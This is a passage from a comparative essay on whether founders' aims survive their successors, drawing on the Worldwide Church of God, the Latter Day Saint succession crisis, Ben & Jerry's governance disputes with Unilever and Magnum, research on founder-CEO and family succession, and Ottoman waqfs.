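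Members had to keep the Saturday Sabbath and seven festivals of the Hebrew Bible. They could not celebrate Christmas or eat pork. They gave a tenth of their gross income to the church, and further tithes paid for them to attend the autumn festival and supported widows and orphans. Armstrong taught that the Trinity was a false doctrine and that God was a family that believers would one day join. In his most popular booklet, he argued that the British and Americans were descended from the lost tribes of Israel, so the Bible's prophecies about Israel were about them.

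Armstrong called himself God's apostle. Evangelists and ministers ranked below him, and ordinary members had no say in running the church. Yet in 1939 he had written that the Bible gave nobody authority over a local congregation. During the 1970s he also changed the date of Pentecost and relaxed the ban on remarriage after divorce, then married a divorced woman himself. A few ministers left over these changes and founded their own churches. Like Lenin and Mao, he revised his own programme, and his followers had to accept the changes or leave.

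Armstrong also had a crown-prince problem. His son Garner Ted, whom WORLD's *The road to Damascus?* describes as the heir apparent, presented the broadcasts and largely ran the church while his father flew around the world to meet heads of state. After years of quarrels, partly over Garner Ted's affairs, Armstrong accused him of plotting to take over and expelled him in 1978. Armstrong put Joseph Tkach in charge of church administration in 1979, but named him as successor only days before dying, aged 93, in January 1986. The late choice fits Zhou's model of rulers and their heirs. Tkach had no great reputation as a preacher or theologian, but people thought him a good administrator who would keep things steady.

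After succeeding Armstrong in 1986, Joseph Tkach at first promised repeatedly to build on his doctrines, according to Overton, Robinson and Smith (1995) in *Did the WCG leaders have a doctrinal agenda?* He published a list of eighteen truths that Armstrong had restored to Christianity, in an article that ended with the thought that not much would be left without them.

Over the next nine years Tkach dropped nearly everything that made the church distinctive. He withdrew Armstrong's last book, *Mystery of the Ages*, although Armstrong had believed that God wrote it through him. In 1993 the church moved close to the ordinary doctrine of the Trinity. On 24 December 1994 Tkach preached for three hours on the changes and announced that the church was now evangelical. Members no longer had to tithe or keep Saturday as the Sabbath. By the end of 1995 the church had also given up its teaching about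 the lost tribes and begun to let members celebrate Christmas.

Some former members suspected that the new leaders had planned all this from the start. But the church's spokesman, Tom Lapacka, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Financial Crisis Grips Worldwide Church of God* (1995) that church leaders had kept studying the Bible and found that it didn't support some of their beliefs. The World Religions and Spirituality Project traces the change to Tkach's son, Joseph Jr., and a few of the son's friends, who had taken courses at Azusa Pacific, an evangelical university nearby. Caplan's theory that leaders lose their faith after looking at the outside world fits the Worldwide Church of God better than it fits the Soviet leaders of 1953.

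Weber's theory of routinization doesn't explain the Worldwide Church of God's reversal. He expected a dead prophet's helpers to protect their incomes, and the church's ministers and headquarters staff lived on compulsory tithes. Stalin's heirs had quickly dropped the purges that threatened their own lives, but Tkach gave up his church's main source of money. Lapacka claimed that the leaders would follow the Bible whatever the consequences for the institution, and their losses make his claim easier to believe.

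Weber helps explain why Tkach could change the church's doctrine. A leader named by the founder gets his authority from that appointment, so Tkach needed no visions of his own. Armstrong had also made obedience part of the doctrine. When Tkach, as pastor-general, contradicted the dead apostle, members could not obey both men. If Armstrong had kept his 1939 view that each congregation governs itself, Tkach would have had no power to change what all the congregations taught.

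### The price of the reversal

The figures come from parties with a stake in the story. Church officials supplied many of them to newspapers and to the Christian Research Institute's *The Worldwide Church of God*, whose evangelical publishers welcomed the change. The count of pastors comes from *WCG Loses Ministry* in The Journal, a newspaper that covers Armstrong's church and its offshoots. The most recent figure is in EBSCO's reference article *Grace Communion International (Worldwide Church of God)*, which uses the name the church adopted in 2009.

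| | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 100,000 baptised, 1988–90 | 30,000 in the mid-2020s | World Religions and Spirituality Project; EBSCO |
| Festival attendance | 83,000 | 53,000 expected in 1995 | Christian Research Institute |
| Income | 100 (taking 1993 as the base) | About 58 in 1995 | Calculated from yearly falls in Christian Research Institute |
| Headquarters posts | 708 | 601 in February 1995 | Los Angeles Times |
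| Pastors in the United States | 267 in late 1994 | 167 within a year | The Journal |

The income figure combines a fall of 10 percent in 1994 with one of 35 percent in 1995 (0.90 × 0.65 = 0.585). Part of the 1995 fall came from people who stayed but stopped tithing once they were free to, so the figure overstates how many left. In February 1995 the church claimed about 92,000 members worldwide, while outsiders estimated 60,000. A few years later the Christian Research Institute reported about 64,000 members in 860 churches, and a peak weekly attendance of 133,000 in 1990. Attendance can exceed membership because it includes children and visitors.

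Church officials and disaffected former members agreed that the doctrinal changes were the main cause of the crisis. The timing supports this, since most of the 37 percent of American pastors who had left did so within three months. The World Religions and Spirituality Project estimates that around thirty thousand members left in total. In 1993, Christianity Today's *Mainstream Moves May Split Worldwide Church of God* had reported forecasts that up to half of the members might leave. The church, now called Grace Communion International, describes itself as less than half its old size. Its leaders do not regret the change, and in the church's *A Church Reborn*, Joseph Tkach thanks God for it while admitting the losses it caused.

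Armstrong's teachings survived among the people who left. Gerald Flurry, a minister who refused to give up *Mystery of the Ages*, founded the Philadelphia Church of God in 1989 to uphold everything Armstrong had taught. Roderick Meredith, the church's longest-serving evangelist, founded the Global Church of God in early 1993. Hundreds of ministers left after the Christmas Eve sermon to found the United Church of God. The following year it claimed at least 17,000 members in more than 300 congregations, according to Religion News Service's *Worldwide Church of God* (1996). The same thing happened in the last version of Marta Veld's invented port, where the people who broke with the founder's organisation carried on the founder's aims.

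Flurry's church also printed and gave away Armstrong's withdrawn book. Tkach's church, which owned the copyright, sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in its favour. Three years later Flurry's church settled the dispute by buying the rights to the book and eighteen other works for three million dollars. Francis's successors had kept his text and taken over its interpretation, whereas Armstrong's official successors used their copyright to try to stop other people from distributing his.

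The offshoots disagree about what loyalty to Armstrong requires. Meredith lost control of Global in 1998 and took about four-fifths of its members with him to start another church. Within fifteen years of the sermon, the original church had produced an estimated 400 splinter groups.

### Joseph Smith's many heirs

Joseph Smith, who founded the Latter Day Saint movement in 1830, left his followers with too many possible successors. On 27 June 1844, a mob shot and killed him and his brother Hyrum, who would have had the best claim to succeed him, in an Illinois jail. In the standard study, *The Mormon Succession Crisis of 1844*, Quinn (1976) counted eight possible methods of succession. Mormon Stories' *Succession Crisis* notes that Smith had said or done something to support each of them. The list at Doctrine and Covenants Central includes a counsellor in the church's presidency, a secret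 appointee, a descendant of Smith and the council of Twelve Apostles. Smith's clerk recorded that Smith had wanted a third brother, Samuel, to succeed him if he and Hyrum both died, but Samuel died five weeks after them.

Sidney Rigdon, Smith's surviving counsellor, proposed himself as the church's guardian. He had assured several apostles that he wanted only a prayer meeting on 8 August and did not expect the people to choose a guardian there, according to the Joseph Smith Papers' *Administrative Records, Volume 1, Part 2 Introduction*. That day the crowd voted for the Twelve, led by Brigham Young. Other members followed James Strang, who produced a letter of appointment he claimed Smith had sent him. In 1860 Smith's son Joseph III became head of a reorganised church.

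The rivals also disagreed about what Smith had stood for. Young's followers practised polygamy, while the reorganised church condemned it and long denied that Smith had ever taught it. Park and Jensen (2012) argue in *Debating Succession* that Smith's theology still contained many tensions in 1844 and could have developed in several directions. If they are right, none of his heirs inherited a finished system. A copy of Smith made that summer would have captured his views while they were still changing, and nobody can know which of the later churches it would have recognised.

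### Do new religions die with their founders?

The Franciscans, the Worldwide Church of God and the Latter Day Saints all outlived their founders, as movements that scholars have studied normally do. *When Prophets Die*, a 1991 collection edited by Miller, uses studies of eleven movements to test the popular belief that a movement falls apart when its founder dies. In the introduction, the religious historian J. Gordon Melton rejects that belief. He argues that new religions usually fail because the public doesn't respond to them or because the founder cannot organise his followers, and that most of those that fail do so in their first ten years. According to *The Survival of New Religious Movements*, a review in the Mormon journal *Dialogue*, only one of the movements in the book, a small American commune called the Spirit Fruit Society, collapsed after its founder's death.

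*The Demise of Religion* (Stausberg, Wright and Cusack, 2020) dates the end of the Spirit Fruit Society to 1930, twenty-two years after its founder, Jacob Beilhart, died. Psychiana, an American movement that Frank B. Robinson started in 1929, is closer to what people expect when a founder dies. Robinson died in 1948, and his son could keep it going only until 1952.

Melton's conclusion is probably right for well-established movements, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Miller did not claim his book was comprehensive, and movements that survived are easier to study. Stausberg and colleagues point out that enthusiastic members and curious outsiders often record how a religion begins, while few people record how it ends. The collection also includes the Unification Church, which could not yet serve as a test because its founder, Sun Myung Moon, lived until 2012. And if most failures come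 in the first ten years, they usually come while the founder is alive, so a movement that still exists when its founder dies has already survived its most dangerous period. Similarly, a dictator who dies in office has already survived the plots against him.

A movement can also survive with very few members. The *Dialogue* review reports that in about 1990 the Shakers had seven members and the largest Latter-day Saint church had more than 7.7 million. Of the churches that rejected Young, only the reorganised one had a sizeable following. The Strangites had fewer than two hundred members.

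A count of surviving movements also doesn't show whether they kept their aims. Melton would count the Worldwide Church of God as a success, since it still exists and a successor to Armstrong leads it. The Shakers kept their founders' rule of celibacy, so they could replace members who died only by converting people or taking in children. After a death in January 2017, only two Shakers were left. Young's church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the United States government was seizing its property. Wilford Woodruff, the president who announced the change, had been one of the Twelve when Smith died.

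## Founder-led firms: Ben and Jerry's and the record of founder replacement

Company founders usually lose their posts while they are still alive, when they sell the firm, hire a manager or fall out with their investors. In companies, unlike in most monarchies, we can therefore see what happens to founding aims when the founder can still defend them but is no longer in charge.

A company can also sign a contract with its buyer, which a court with authority over both sides can enforce. Francis of Assisi had no such remedy, and Gregory IX ruled that he could not bind a successor who held the same office. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield relied on such a contract when Unilever, a multinational maker of food and household goods, bought their ice cream company in 2000.

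### A mission written into a merger agreement

Cohen and Greenfield opened their first shop in 1978 in a former petrol station in Burlington, Vermont. Ten years later the company adopted a three-part mission to make good ice cream, earn a profit, and improve people's lives near home and around the world. It gave 7.5 percent of its pre-tax profit to charity and bought brownies from a New York bakery that hired people who struggled to find work elsewhere. For years it also capped the highest salary at five times the lowest, and later at seven times. It dropped the cap in 1994 to recruit an outside chief executive to replace Cohen. Like Lenin and Armstrong, the founders gave up one of their own rules while they were still influential.

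In April 2000, Unilever announced an offer of $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, which had yearly sales of $237 million (Unilever 2000). In *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012), law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz argue that the directors could have refused, because the founders held shares with extra votes, the company's charitable foundation had a say over mergers, and Vermont law let directors consider people other than shareholders. They call the common belief that the law forced the directors to accept the highest bid a "popular legend". In a joint statement quoted by Food Online (2000), the founders said they would have preferred to stay independent but hoped the company would expand its role in society under Unilever.

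They did obtain unusual terms. The merger agreement, which Cohen later made public by attaching it to his *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022), set up a board of eleven, separate from Unilever's own. Seven members, the Class I directors, came at first from the old board and chose their own replacements, much like the dockworkers on Marta Veld's invented Harbour Council. An investor group called Meadowbrook Lane chose two, Unilever chose one, and the chief executive had the last seat. Unilever owned all the shares, but it promised to elect whomever each group of directors nominated and to remove a director only if a majority of that director's group asked for it in writing.

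The agreement divided the power to run the company between this board and Unilever. One clause lists the people outside the two companies who could sue if someone broke particular promises.

| Subject | Who decided | Outsiders with a right to sue |
|---|---|---|
| The social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" | None |
| New products, marketing and use of the brand name | The chief executive, but the board could block him | None |
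| Choosing and removing directors | Each group of directors | Individual directors |
| Hiring and firing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee that began as Cohen and Greenfield | None |
| The yearly business plan | Unilever, if the two sides could not agree | None |
| Yearly donations | The board divided them up; after ten years Unilever could stop them if it reasonably objected to the foundation's work | None |
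| Staff benefits, a living wage and staying in Vermont | The company, partly under promises lasting two to five years | Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, acting together |

Anything the agreement did not give to the board belonged to Unilever.

Two directors, Morgan and Furman, could sue Unilever, at the company's expense, if it broke the agreement's promises on staff, wages, the Vermont offices and a fund for small suppliers. Food Online reported at the time that this right would protect the social mission, but it did not cover the mission. The clause named the two men personally and did not provide for replacements, so their right to sue together would end when either died. Only the parties to the agreement could enforce the promise about the mission, and after the merger those were Unilever's American subsidiary, Conopco, and Ben & Jerry's, which Conopco owned.

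### The board against its owner

The arrangement held for about twenty years, with some quarrels. In 2012 Ben & Jerry's became a certified B Corporation, meaning it met certain social and environmental standards. The Class I directors kept choosing people who shared the old board's outlook, so the founders' aims survived several changes of membership without the founders' supervision.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, sued over the loss of a 34-year business relationship, and a group of investors sued Unilever, claiming that it had misled them about the decision. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli rights to Zinger, who could then keep selling in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's board voted five to two to sue Unilever, and Fortune (2022) reports that both votes against came from directors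 Unilever had appointed. Unilever said it had the right to make the deal. A judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled that December.

The peace lasted less than two years. In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, accusing it of blocking public statements about the war in Gaza and threatening to dissolve the board. By then boycotts over the war had reduced Unilever's sales in Indonesia and other Muslim-majority countries, giving it a commercial reason to want silence. Its chief executive, Hein Schumacher, had said that Unilever took no position on such matters but that the Ben & Jerry's board sometimes gave its views. Ben & Jerry's countered in its lawsuit that Unilever had not stayed neutral on Russia's invasion of Ukraine (Fortune, 2024).

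In March 2025 the board told the court that Unilever was removing David Stever as chief executive of Ben & Jerry's because he supported its activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said he had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Even if the board was right about the motive, the agreement let Unilever dismiss him as long as it consulted first.

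Greenfield resigned in September 2025, 47 years after he and Cohen started the company. In a public letter he wrote that the independence they had secured in the sale was gone. Unilever's ice cream division, which was about to become a separate business called the Magnum Ice Cream Company, replied that it disagreed and had tried to talk to both founders. The separation took place in December, and Unilever kept 19.9 percent of the shares. Magnum, the new owner of Ben & Jerry's, had not negotiated the 2000 agreement but says it follows it. At Unilever, nobody who led the company when it made its promises was still in charge when the quarrel over the West Bank began.

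### Nine years and out

That same December, Ben & Jerry's announced that nobody who had served on its board for more than nine years could stand for another term. The rule counted years already served, so it ended the terms of three independent directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined in 2008. By January 2026, six of the eight members had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

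The directors point to a clause in the agreement that forbids the owner to remove a Class I director unless a majority of the Class I directors ask for it in writing. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) quotes the clause. Magnum says that it did not remove anyone and that the directors became ineligible for re-election. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026) reports Magnum's claim that the contract allowed this.

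The text seems to favour the directors. It required the owner to elect the candidates whom the Class I directors nominated each year, and it applied the term "Ineligible Director" only to those who had obstructed the sale in 2000. But Magnum can reply that a one-year term gives no director a right to stay indefinitely, and many companies limit directors to about nine or ten years. Such a limit is also a reasonable precaution against a board that picks its own members and has stopped listening to anyone else.

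Magnum has also accused Mittal of personal misconduct, calling her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The foundation rejected the allegations against her in its filing. Mittal is suing Unilever for defamation and says the company threatened to accuse her publicly of financial misconduct unless she left. Eslinger's *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY* (2026) reports that at the end of October a federal judge in California said he was unlikely to dismiss her case but might move it to New York.

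The foundation lost its funding in 2025. Magnum and Ben & Jerry's say that an audit found financial mismanagement and conflicts of interest at the foundation, and that its trustees would not agree to reforms. They have not published the audit, which Unilever backed, and Cohen denies what they say it found. If the findings are accurate, the agreement gave the owner grounds to stop paying, because the ten years of guaranteed payments had ended long before. In August 2026 Wells-Spackman reported for the Vermont news site VTDigger that the foundation had lost its office and expected to run out of reserves by the end of the year, and that a new charitable arm under the company would replace it.

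### Who may go to court

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the claims against Unilever and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the Class I directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He accepted that this was "in tension" with the powers the agreement gave the board, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). He did not decide whether Unilever had silenced the board. Ben & Jerry's dropped out of the case, and Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

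The board therefore had primary responsibility for the social mission but could not go to court to defend it. Only the company could do that, and the owner appoints the person who manages it. Gregory IX would have recognised this weakness, since the founders had found an authority above their successors but had not given anyone independent the right to appeal to it.

Two kinds of claim survived. The first concerns money from the 2022 settlement, including $2.5 million for Ben & Jerry's and yearly payments to support Palestinian almond farmers. In the second, former directors challenge the new rules on who may serve on the board. This closely matches the agreement, which let individual directors enforce only one part of the board's protection, the rules on appointing and removing directors.

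Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new Class I directors: a civil rights lawyer, the head of a progressive think tank and an environmental campaigner. The company recruited them through a search agency that is itself a certified B Corporation, according to ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry's appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance*. Cohen told VTDigger that they seemed like very good people but that the company had appointed them illegally. If the court agrees with him, the former directors could get their seats back.

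In October Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a plan to buy the company from Magnum and give its workers shares. Magnum answered that the brand was thriving and not for sale, and that the brand would spend less on its social mission if it left, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand*.

### Has the mission gone?

In its defense, the company still campaigns on voting rights and on humanitarian routes into the United States, its new directors have progressive records, and its new chief executive, Jochanan Senf, says that growth and social impact go together. The agreement defined the mission as the company's historical aims "as they may evolve from time to time". The 1988 mission does not mention Gaza, and a director who thought that ice cream companies should avoid foreign wars could claim to be faithful to it.

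But the two sides now disagree about the company's politics. RTTNews reports that Magnum wants Ben & Jerry's to be "values-driven" and "non-partisan". Cohen says the question is whether it will keep taking stands that some people dislike. Under the agreement, the board was supposed to settle such arguments, but the owner has now replaced most of its members. It is therefore clearer that this safeguard has failed than that the founding aims have. A fair test of those aims will come when the new directors want to say something that costs Magnum money.

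Neither founder had died when this happened. Greenfield opposed the changes but could only leave, because he no longer owned the company. A founder who never died would have been in the same position, and so would an AI manager whose owner wanted something else. Other founders have tried to avoid the problem by leaving ownership to a trust or a foundation with a perpetual deed.

### Why successful founders lose their jobs

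One company cannot show how common any of this is. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 202 American internet start-ups in *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003). As Kokkonen and Sundell did for kings, he estimated how a leader's risk of losing his post changed over time and after particular events.

Founders were more likely to be replaced after two events they hope for: finishing the product and raising money from outside investors, especially a large amount. A founder who is good at building something may know little about sales, accounts or managing hundreds of people, so the company needs a different kind of leader once the product is finished. Investors usually take seats on the board in exchange for their money, and can then outvote the founder. Wasserman called this a paradox because a founder who does neither may keep his job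 for longer.

His 2008 article *The Founder's Dilemma* covered 212 start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. After three years, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter still held the post when their companies first sold shares to the public. Four out of five of those who gave up the post were forced out.

These start-ups came mostly from the internet boom and needed a lot of money quickly, so the figures probably overstate how often founders lose control in an ordinary family business. But most of these founders were far from retirement and lost their jobs because the work had changed or somebody else controlled the votes.

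Founders who keep control also tend to have companies with lower valuations. In *The throne vs. the kingdom* (2017), Wasserman examined 6,130 American start-ups and found that a founder's remaining chief executive and founders' keeping control of the board were each associated with a valuation 17 to 22 percent lower. Some of this gap may exist because investors demand control of the most promising companies. A founder who cares about a purpose may gladly accept the lower valuation, and Wasserman did not record the companies' purposes.

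### Heirs and profits

Founders who avoid outside investors often hand the company to a son or daughter. A simple comparison of companies run by heirs with those run by outsiders would be misleading, because parents may pass on a company only when it is healthy or the child is able, and call in an outsider when it is in trouble.

In *Inside the Family Firm* (2007), Morten Bennedsen, Kasper Meisner Nielsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used the sex of a departing chief executive's first child to study how family succession affects profits. They matched records of more than five thousand changes of chief executive in Denmark with records of the departing leaders' children. The family kept the post in about 39 percent of cases when the first child was a boy and about 29 percent when it was a girl. The sex of the first child is a matter of chance and should not affect profits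 in any other way, so any difference in how the two groups of companies fared after the change must come from the additional families that kept control because their first child was a boy.

The calculation divides one difference by another:

effect of a family successor = (change in profitability, first-born boys − change in profitability, first-born girls) ÷ (share of family successors, first-born boys − share of family successors, first-born girls)

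Only about ten companies in every hundred (0.10) have a family successor because of the child's sex. Suppose a family successor lowers profitability by 4 points, so that a company that earned 10 kroner a year on every 100 kroner of assets now earns 6. Average profitability would then fall by only about 0.4 points more in the boys' companies than in the girls'. Detecting a gap that small takes thousands of companies.

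Bennedsen and his co-authors estimated that profitability fell by at least four percentage points when a family member took over, much more than a simple comparison suggested. The fall was largest in large companies and in industries that were growing fast or needed highly skilled staff. The method measures the effect only in families that would have chosen an outsider if their first child had been a girl. It leaves out parents who chose the ablest of several children regardless of sex, and those children might do well.

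Pérez-González had reached a similar conclusion about large American companies in *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (2006). Of 335 changes of chief executive at publicly traded companies, 122 brought in someone related to the departing leader, the founder or a large shareholder. Companies that chose relatives then did worse in profitability and market value relative to assets than those that promoted unrelated people. The decline was concentrated in companies where the relative had not attended a selective college. That fits the idea that these heirs would not have won the job in open competition, although a college's selectivity is a crude measure of someone's ability decades later.

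Eldest sons have a poor record as managers too. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and scored how well each company was run. They reported that family-owned companies that passed control to the eldest son were among the worst managed. Primogeniture made European kings safer because it ruled out rival claims. Family companies seldom face violent succession fights, so they gain less from the rule but still get a leader who wasn't chosen for ability.

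None of these studies tested whether the heir wanted what the founder had wanted. Lower profit could even reflect loyalty to a founder who had cared more about his workers than his income. *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms* (2007), by David Sraer and David Thesmar, provides some support for this. It measured what heirs did with their companies as well as what the companies earned, using companies on the French stock market between 1994 and 2000. Those run by founders' descendants cut fewer jobs when their industry's sales fell. They also paid lower wages, perhaps because workers accepted less money in return for security. But these companies were more profitable than companies without a controlling family, unlike the heirs' companies in Denmark and the United States. Sraer and Thesmar had no accident of birth to separate cause from effect, so the French companies may have kept family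 leaders because they were doing well.

### Do a founder's rules outlast the founder?

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies is the closest thing to a statistical study of whether founders' aims survive in their companies. From 1994 James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton followed nearly 200 young technology companies in and around Silicon Valley. They asked founders how they had originally thought about hiring, motivating and supervising people, and asked the current chief executives the same questions. Most answers fitted one of five models. In the commitment model, for example, the company hired people who suited its culture, expected them to stay for years and relied on colleagues to keep one another in line. In the bureaucratic model it hired for particular skills and relied on written procedures.

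The founder's model had a lasting effect. In *Building the Iron Cage* (1999), Baron, Hannan and Burton found that as companies grew, those whose founders had favoured bureaucracy employed more managers and administrators than those whose founders had favoured commitment. Baron and Hannan later reported that the founder's model predicted this number better than the current chief executive's model did. A new leader could thus favour a different model and still run an organisation whose size and shape the founder had largely decided.

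Leaders could replace a company's employment model, but *Labor Pains* (2001), by the same three researchers, found that more employees left when the model changed, and that companies that lost more employees later grew more slowly. People hired under the old model had joined partly because of it. Something similar happened in the Worldwide Church of God, where ministers and members left after Tkach withdrew the doctrines that had attracted them.

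This persistence may depend on how young the companies were, since many of the employees the founder had hired were still there. Founders also had to remember what they had believed some years earlier, and may have adjusted their memories to fit the company they ended up with. A company could also keep its founder's way of organising people while changing its purpose. If it kept the same hiring rules for decades but moved from making medical equipment to making weapons, the Stanford researchers would have recorded no change.

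## Endowments that fixed the founder's wishes: the waqf and Franklin's loan funds

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield left their social mission to a board that could reinterpret it. Other founders, trusting their successors less, set property aside for a purpose, wrote down how to use it, and required managers to follow those instructions. The instructions stayed the same as managers changed, so these endowments are a close historical parallel to a leader whose will never changes.

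### How a waqf worked

A waqf is an endowment under Islamic law, named from an Arabic word for stopping. The economist Timur Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, describes it as a trust that a living man or woman sets up to provide a chosen service forever, funded by income from property that nobody may sell again. Jurists worked out its form from about 755. A thousand years later the Ottoman Empire had some 20,000 waqfs, and one estimate puts their combined income at a third of the state's. They paid for mosques, hospitals, soup kitchens and inns, and a few funded guild picnics or the welfare of storks.

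The founder of a waqf declared, normally in a written deed, that he was taking property out of circulation for a stated purpose, and registered the declaration with the Islamic court. He named the first manager, who could be himself, and usually set rules for choosing later ones. The manager hired the staff and spent the income, but had to follow the deed exactly. A local judge supervised him and settled disputes. If the purpose became impossible to fulfil, the income went to the poor, and since there would always be poor people, the waqf never had to end.

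Founders of waqfs had motives besides charity. Rulers often confiscated private wealth but hesitated to touch property that sacred law protected, and a founder could pay himself and his relatives as managers. Kuran cites a study of eighteenth-century Ottoman waqfs in which 18 percent were strictly charitable, 7 percent served only the founder's family, and 75 percent served both purposes. The permanent aims of most waqfs therefore included providing for the founder's descendants.

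### What the deed could not foresee

Kuran calls the principle behind this "static perpetuity" and argues that it made waqfs more and more wasteful as the economy changed. He imagines a founder who endows an inn for caravans, which empties two centuries later when the trade routes shift. Unless the deed allowed it, the manager could not spend the money on a port, or even on another inn along the new route, and he could not plant apple trees on a farm that the founder had set aside for cabbages. Many Ottoman deeds listed changes that a manager could make, but he could normally make only one set of them, and after that the terms were final.

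Hurrem, the wife of Sultan Suleyman the Magnificent, endowed a soup kitchen, a mosque and two hostels in Jerusalem in 1552 with the income from 26 villages and much other property. In 1789 some of the staff wanted a money changer to help with the growing turnover, but the manager refused to hire one because Hurrem had not provided for the post. Half a century after Turkey abolished the monarchy, some mosques in Anatolia still ended their services with prayers for the health of the reigning sultan in Istanbul, as their deeds required.

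Some founders endowed money instead of land, although strict law required immovable property. The managers of these cash waqfs lent the money at interest and spent what it earned. One eighteenth-century deed required them to lend at exactly 10 percent and only to merchants in the town of Amasya. When market rates rose, the fixed rate subsidized the borrowers. In Bursa the borrowers included the managers, who lent the money on to moneylenders in Ankara and Istanbul, where rates were higher. Only about a fifth of cash waqfs lasted longer than a century.

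Kuran argues from such cases that, with so much property tied to old purposes, Middle Eastern cities could not easily pay for modern sewers, street lighting and piped water in the nineteenth century, and had to import the idea of municipal government from Europe. Istanbul's municipal government began work in 1856. The timing fits his argument, but Istanbul differed from Paris in many other ways by then, and he does not measure how much of the gap came from the waqf.

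### Managers, judges and loopholes

In practice, people constantly worked around the deeds. The law limited leases to one year for buildings and three for land, so tenants had little reason to make repairs. Managers therefore signed long leases that lapsed for a few days and then resumed. The tenants looked after the property, but their children inherited the leases and in time claimed to own it. A manager might also bribe a judge to approve an exchange of land that was bad for the endowment but benefited one of the manager's relatives. In the early sixteenth century, a judge in Cairo ruled that the land under al-Azhar, the city's mosque and college, could go to a buyer who wanted to build a mansion.

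A vague deed was easier to adapt but also easier to abuse. Hurrem intended her endowment for the poor and the weak, but she also mentioned righteous believers who lived near the holy places, and almost any Muslim in Jerusalem could claim to be one. By the eighteenth century some of the city's richest families drew income from it, and an Ottoman governor had got himself onto the payroll. The government in Istanbul repeatedly cut the list of beneficiaries, and each time the managers put the wealthy back on.

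Many historians now think the waqf was flexible enough to adapt. In *Calling All Waqf Haters* (2021), the anthropologist Nada Moumtaz complains that people still see it as a frozen obstacle to trade although scholars have debunked the idea, and she quotes the historian Randi Deguilhem's remark that endowed properties "often changed hands". The historian Miriam Hoexter found that the managers of an Algerian waqf for the benefit of Mecca and Medina had the authority to sell, buy and exchange property, and did so shrewdly enough to enlarge the waqf between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. When a seventeenth-century Palestinian jurist was asked whether the endowment of a mosque whose congregation had moved away could go to another mosque, he answered that there was room for disagreement, which in practice let a reasonable transfer go ahead.

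Accounts differ on whether a founder could change a waqf's purpose. IslamicMarkets' *The Ten Conditions of Waqf* lists the right to change the deed's conditions and original purpose among the founder's powers, whereas Kuran writes that ordinarily not even the founder could alter a waqf's goals. Both may be right if a founder had to reserve the power when he drew up the deed.

Kuran acknowledges the evidence of flexibility but replies that changes were difficult to make. If a deed did not mention a change, it counted as prohibited. Relatives who had lost an inheritance were ready to sue over any change, and judges disagreed about how literally to read the founder's words. He adds, correctly, that changes nobody dared to attempt would not appear in the court records historians use, but this also means those records can never prove him wrong.

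The two sides are arguing about whether waqfs used their property well, which is a separate question from whether they kept their aims. The managers in Algiers changed the property but went on serving Mecca and Medina. Hurrem's deed, like Francis's Testament, kept its wording but lost much of its force, and much of her money ended up with people she would hardly have called needy.

### When rulers wanted the money

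For a long time religion protected waqfs from the state. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, six rulers of Egypt tried to seize major waqfs, and most of the attempts failed because judges resisted. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took hundreds of villages from waqfs in the 1470s, and his son gave them back.

The protection weakened later. In 1630 Koçi Bey, an adviser at the Ottoman palace, urged the sultan to take over most waqfs, arguing that they were merely devices for preserving family fortunes. Egypt nationalised the land of its existing waqfs in 1812. Under reforms that began in 1839, the Ottoman government put every waqf in the empire under a ministry, which spent the pooled income on new palaces, streetcars and foreign debt. Kuran thinks that waqfs had by then lost, through waste and corruption, the public respect that used to protect them.

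Rigid rules cannot be the whole explanation, because English endowments ended in a similar way under different laws. Henry VIII closed the monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land. In 1547 the government of his son Edward VI abolished the chantries, which paid priests to say masses for the souls of their founders. Both governments needed money, and the Reformation had made the endowments easier to attack. An endowment lasts only while the state is willing to enforce its deed, even if its managers follow the deed faithfully.

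The governments of Egypt, Turkey, Morocco and Iran have since given the waqf a new legal form. It can now own property and go to court in its own name, and a board can run it with wide powers to change its investments and spending. Kuran reads these reforms as an admission that the old form was too rigid.

### Franklin's arithmetic

Benjamin Franklin, the American printer, scientist and statesman, designed an endowment to last two hundred years. Two friends had lent him the money to set up his printing business in Philadelphia, and he wanted to do the same for other young men after his death. In *Codicil to his Will*, dated June 1789, ten months before he died, he left £1,000 each to Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia. American History's *Ben Franklins Gift That Keeps On Giving* (2010) puts each sum at roughly $100,000 in 2008 money.

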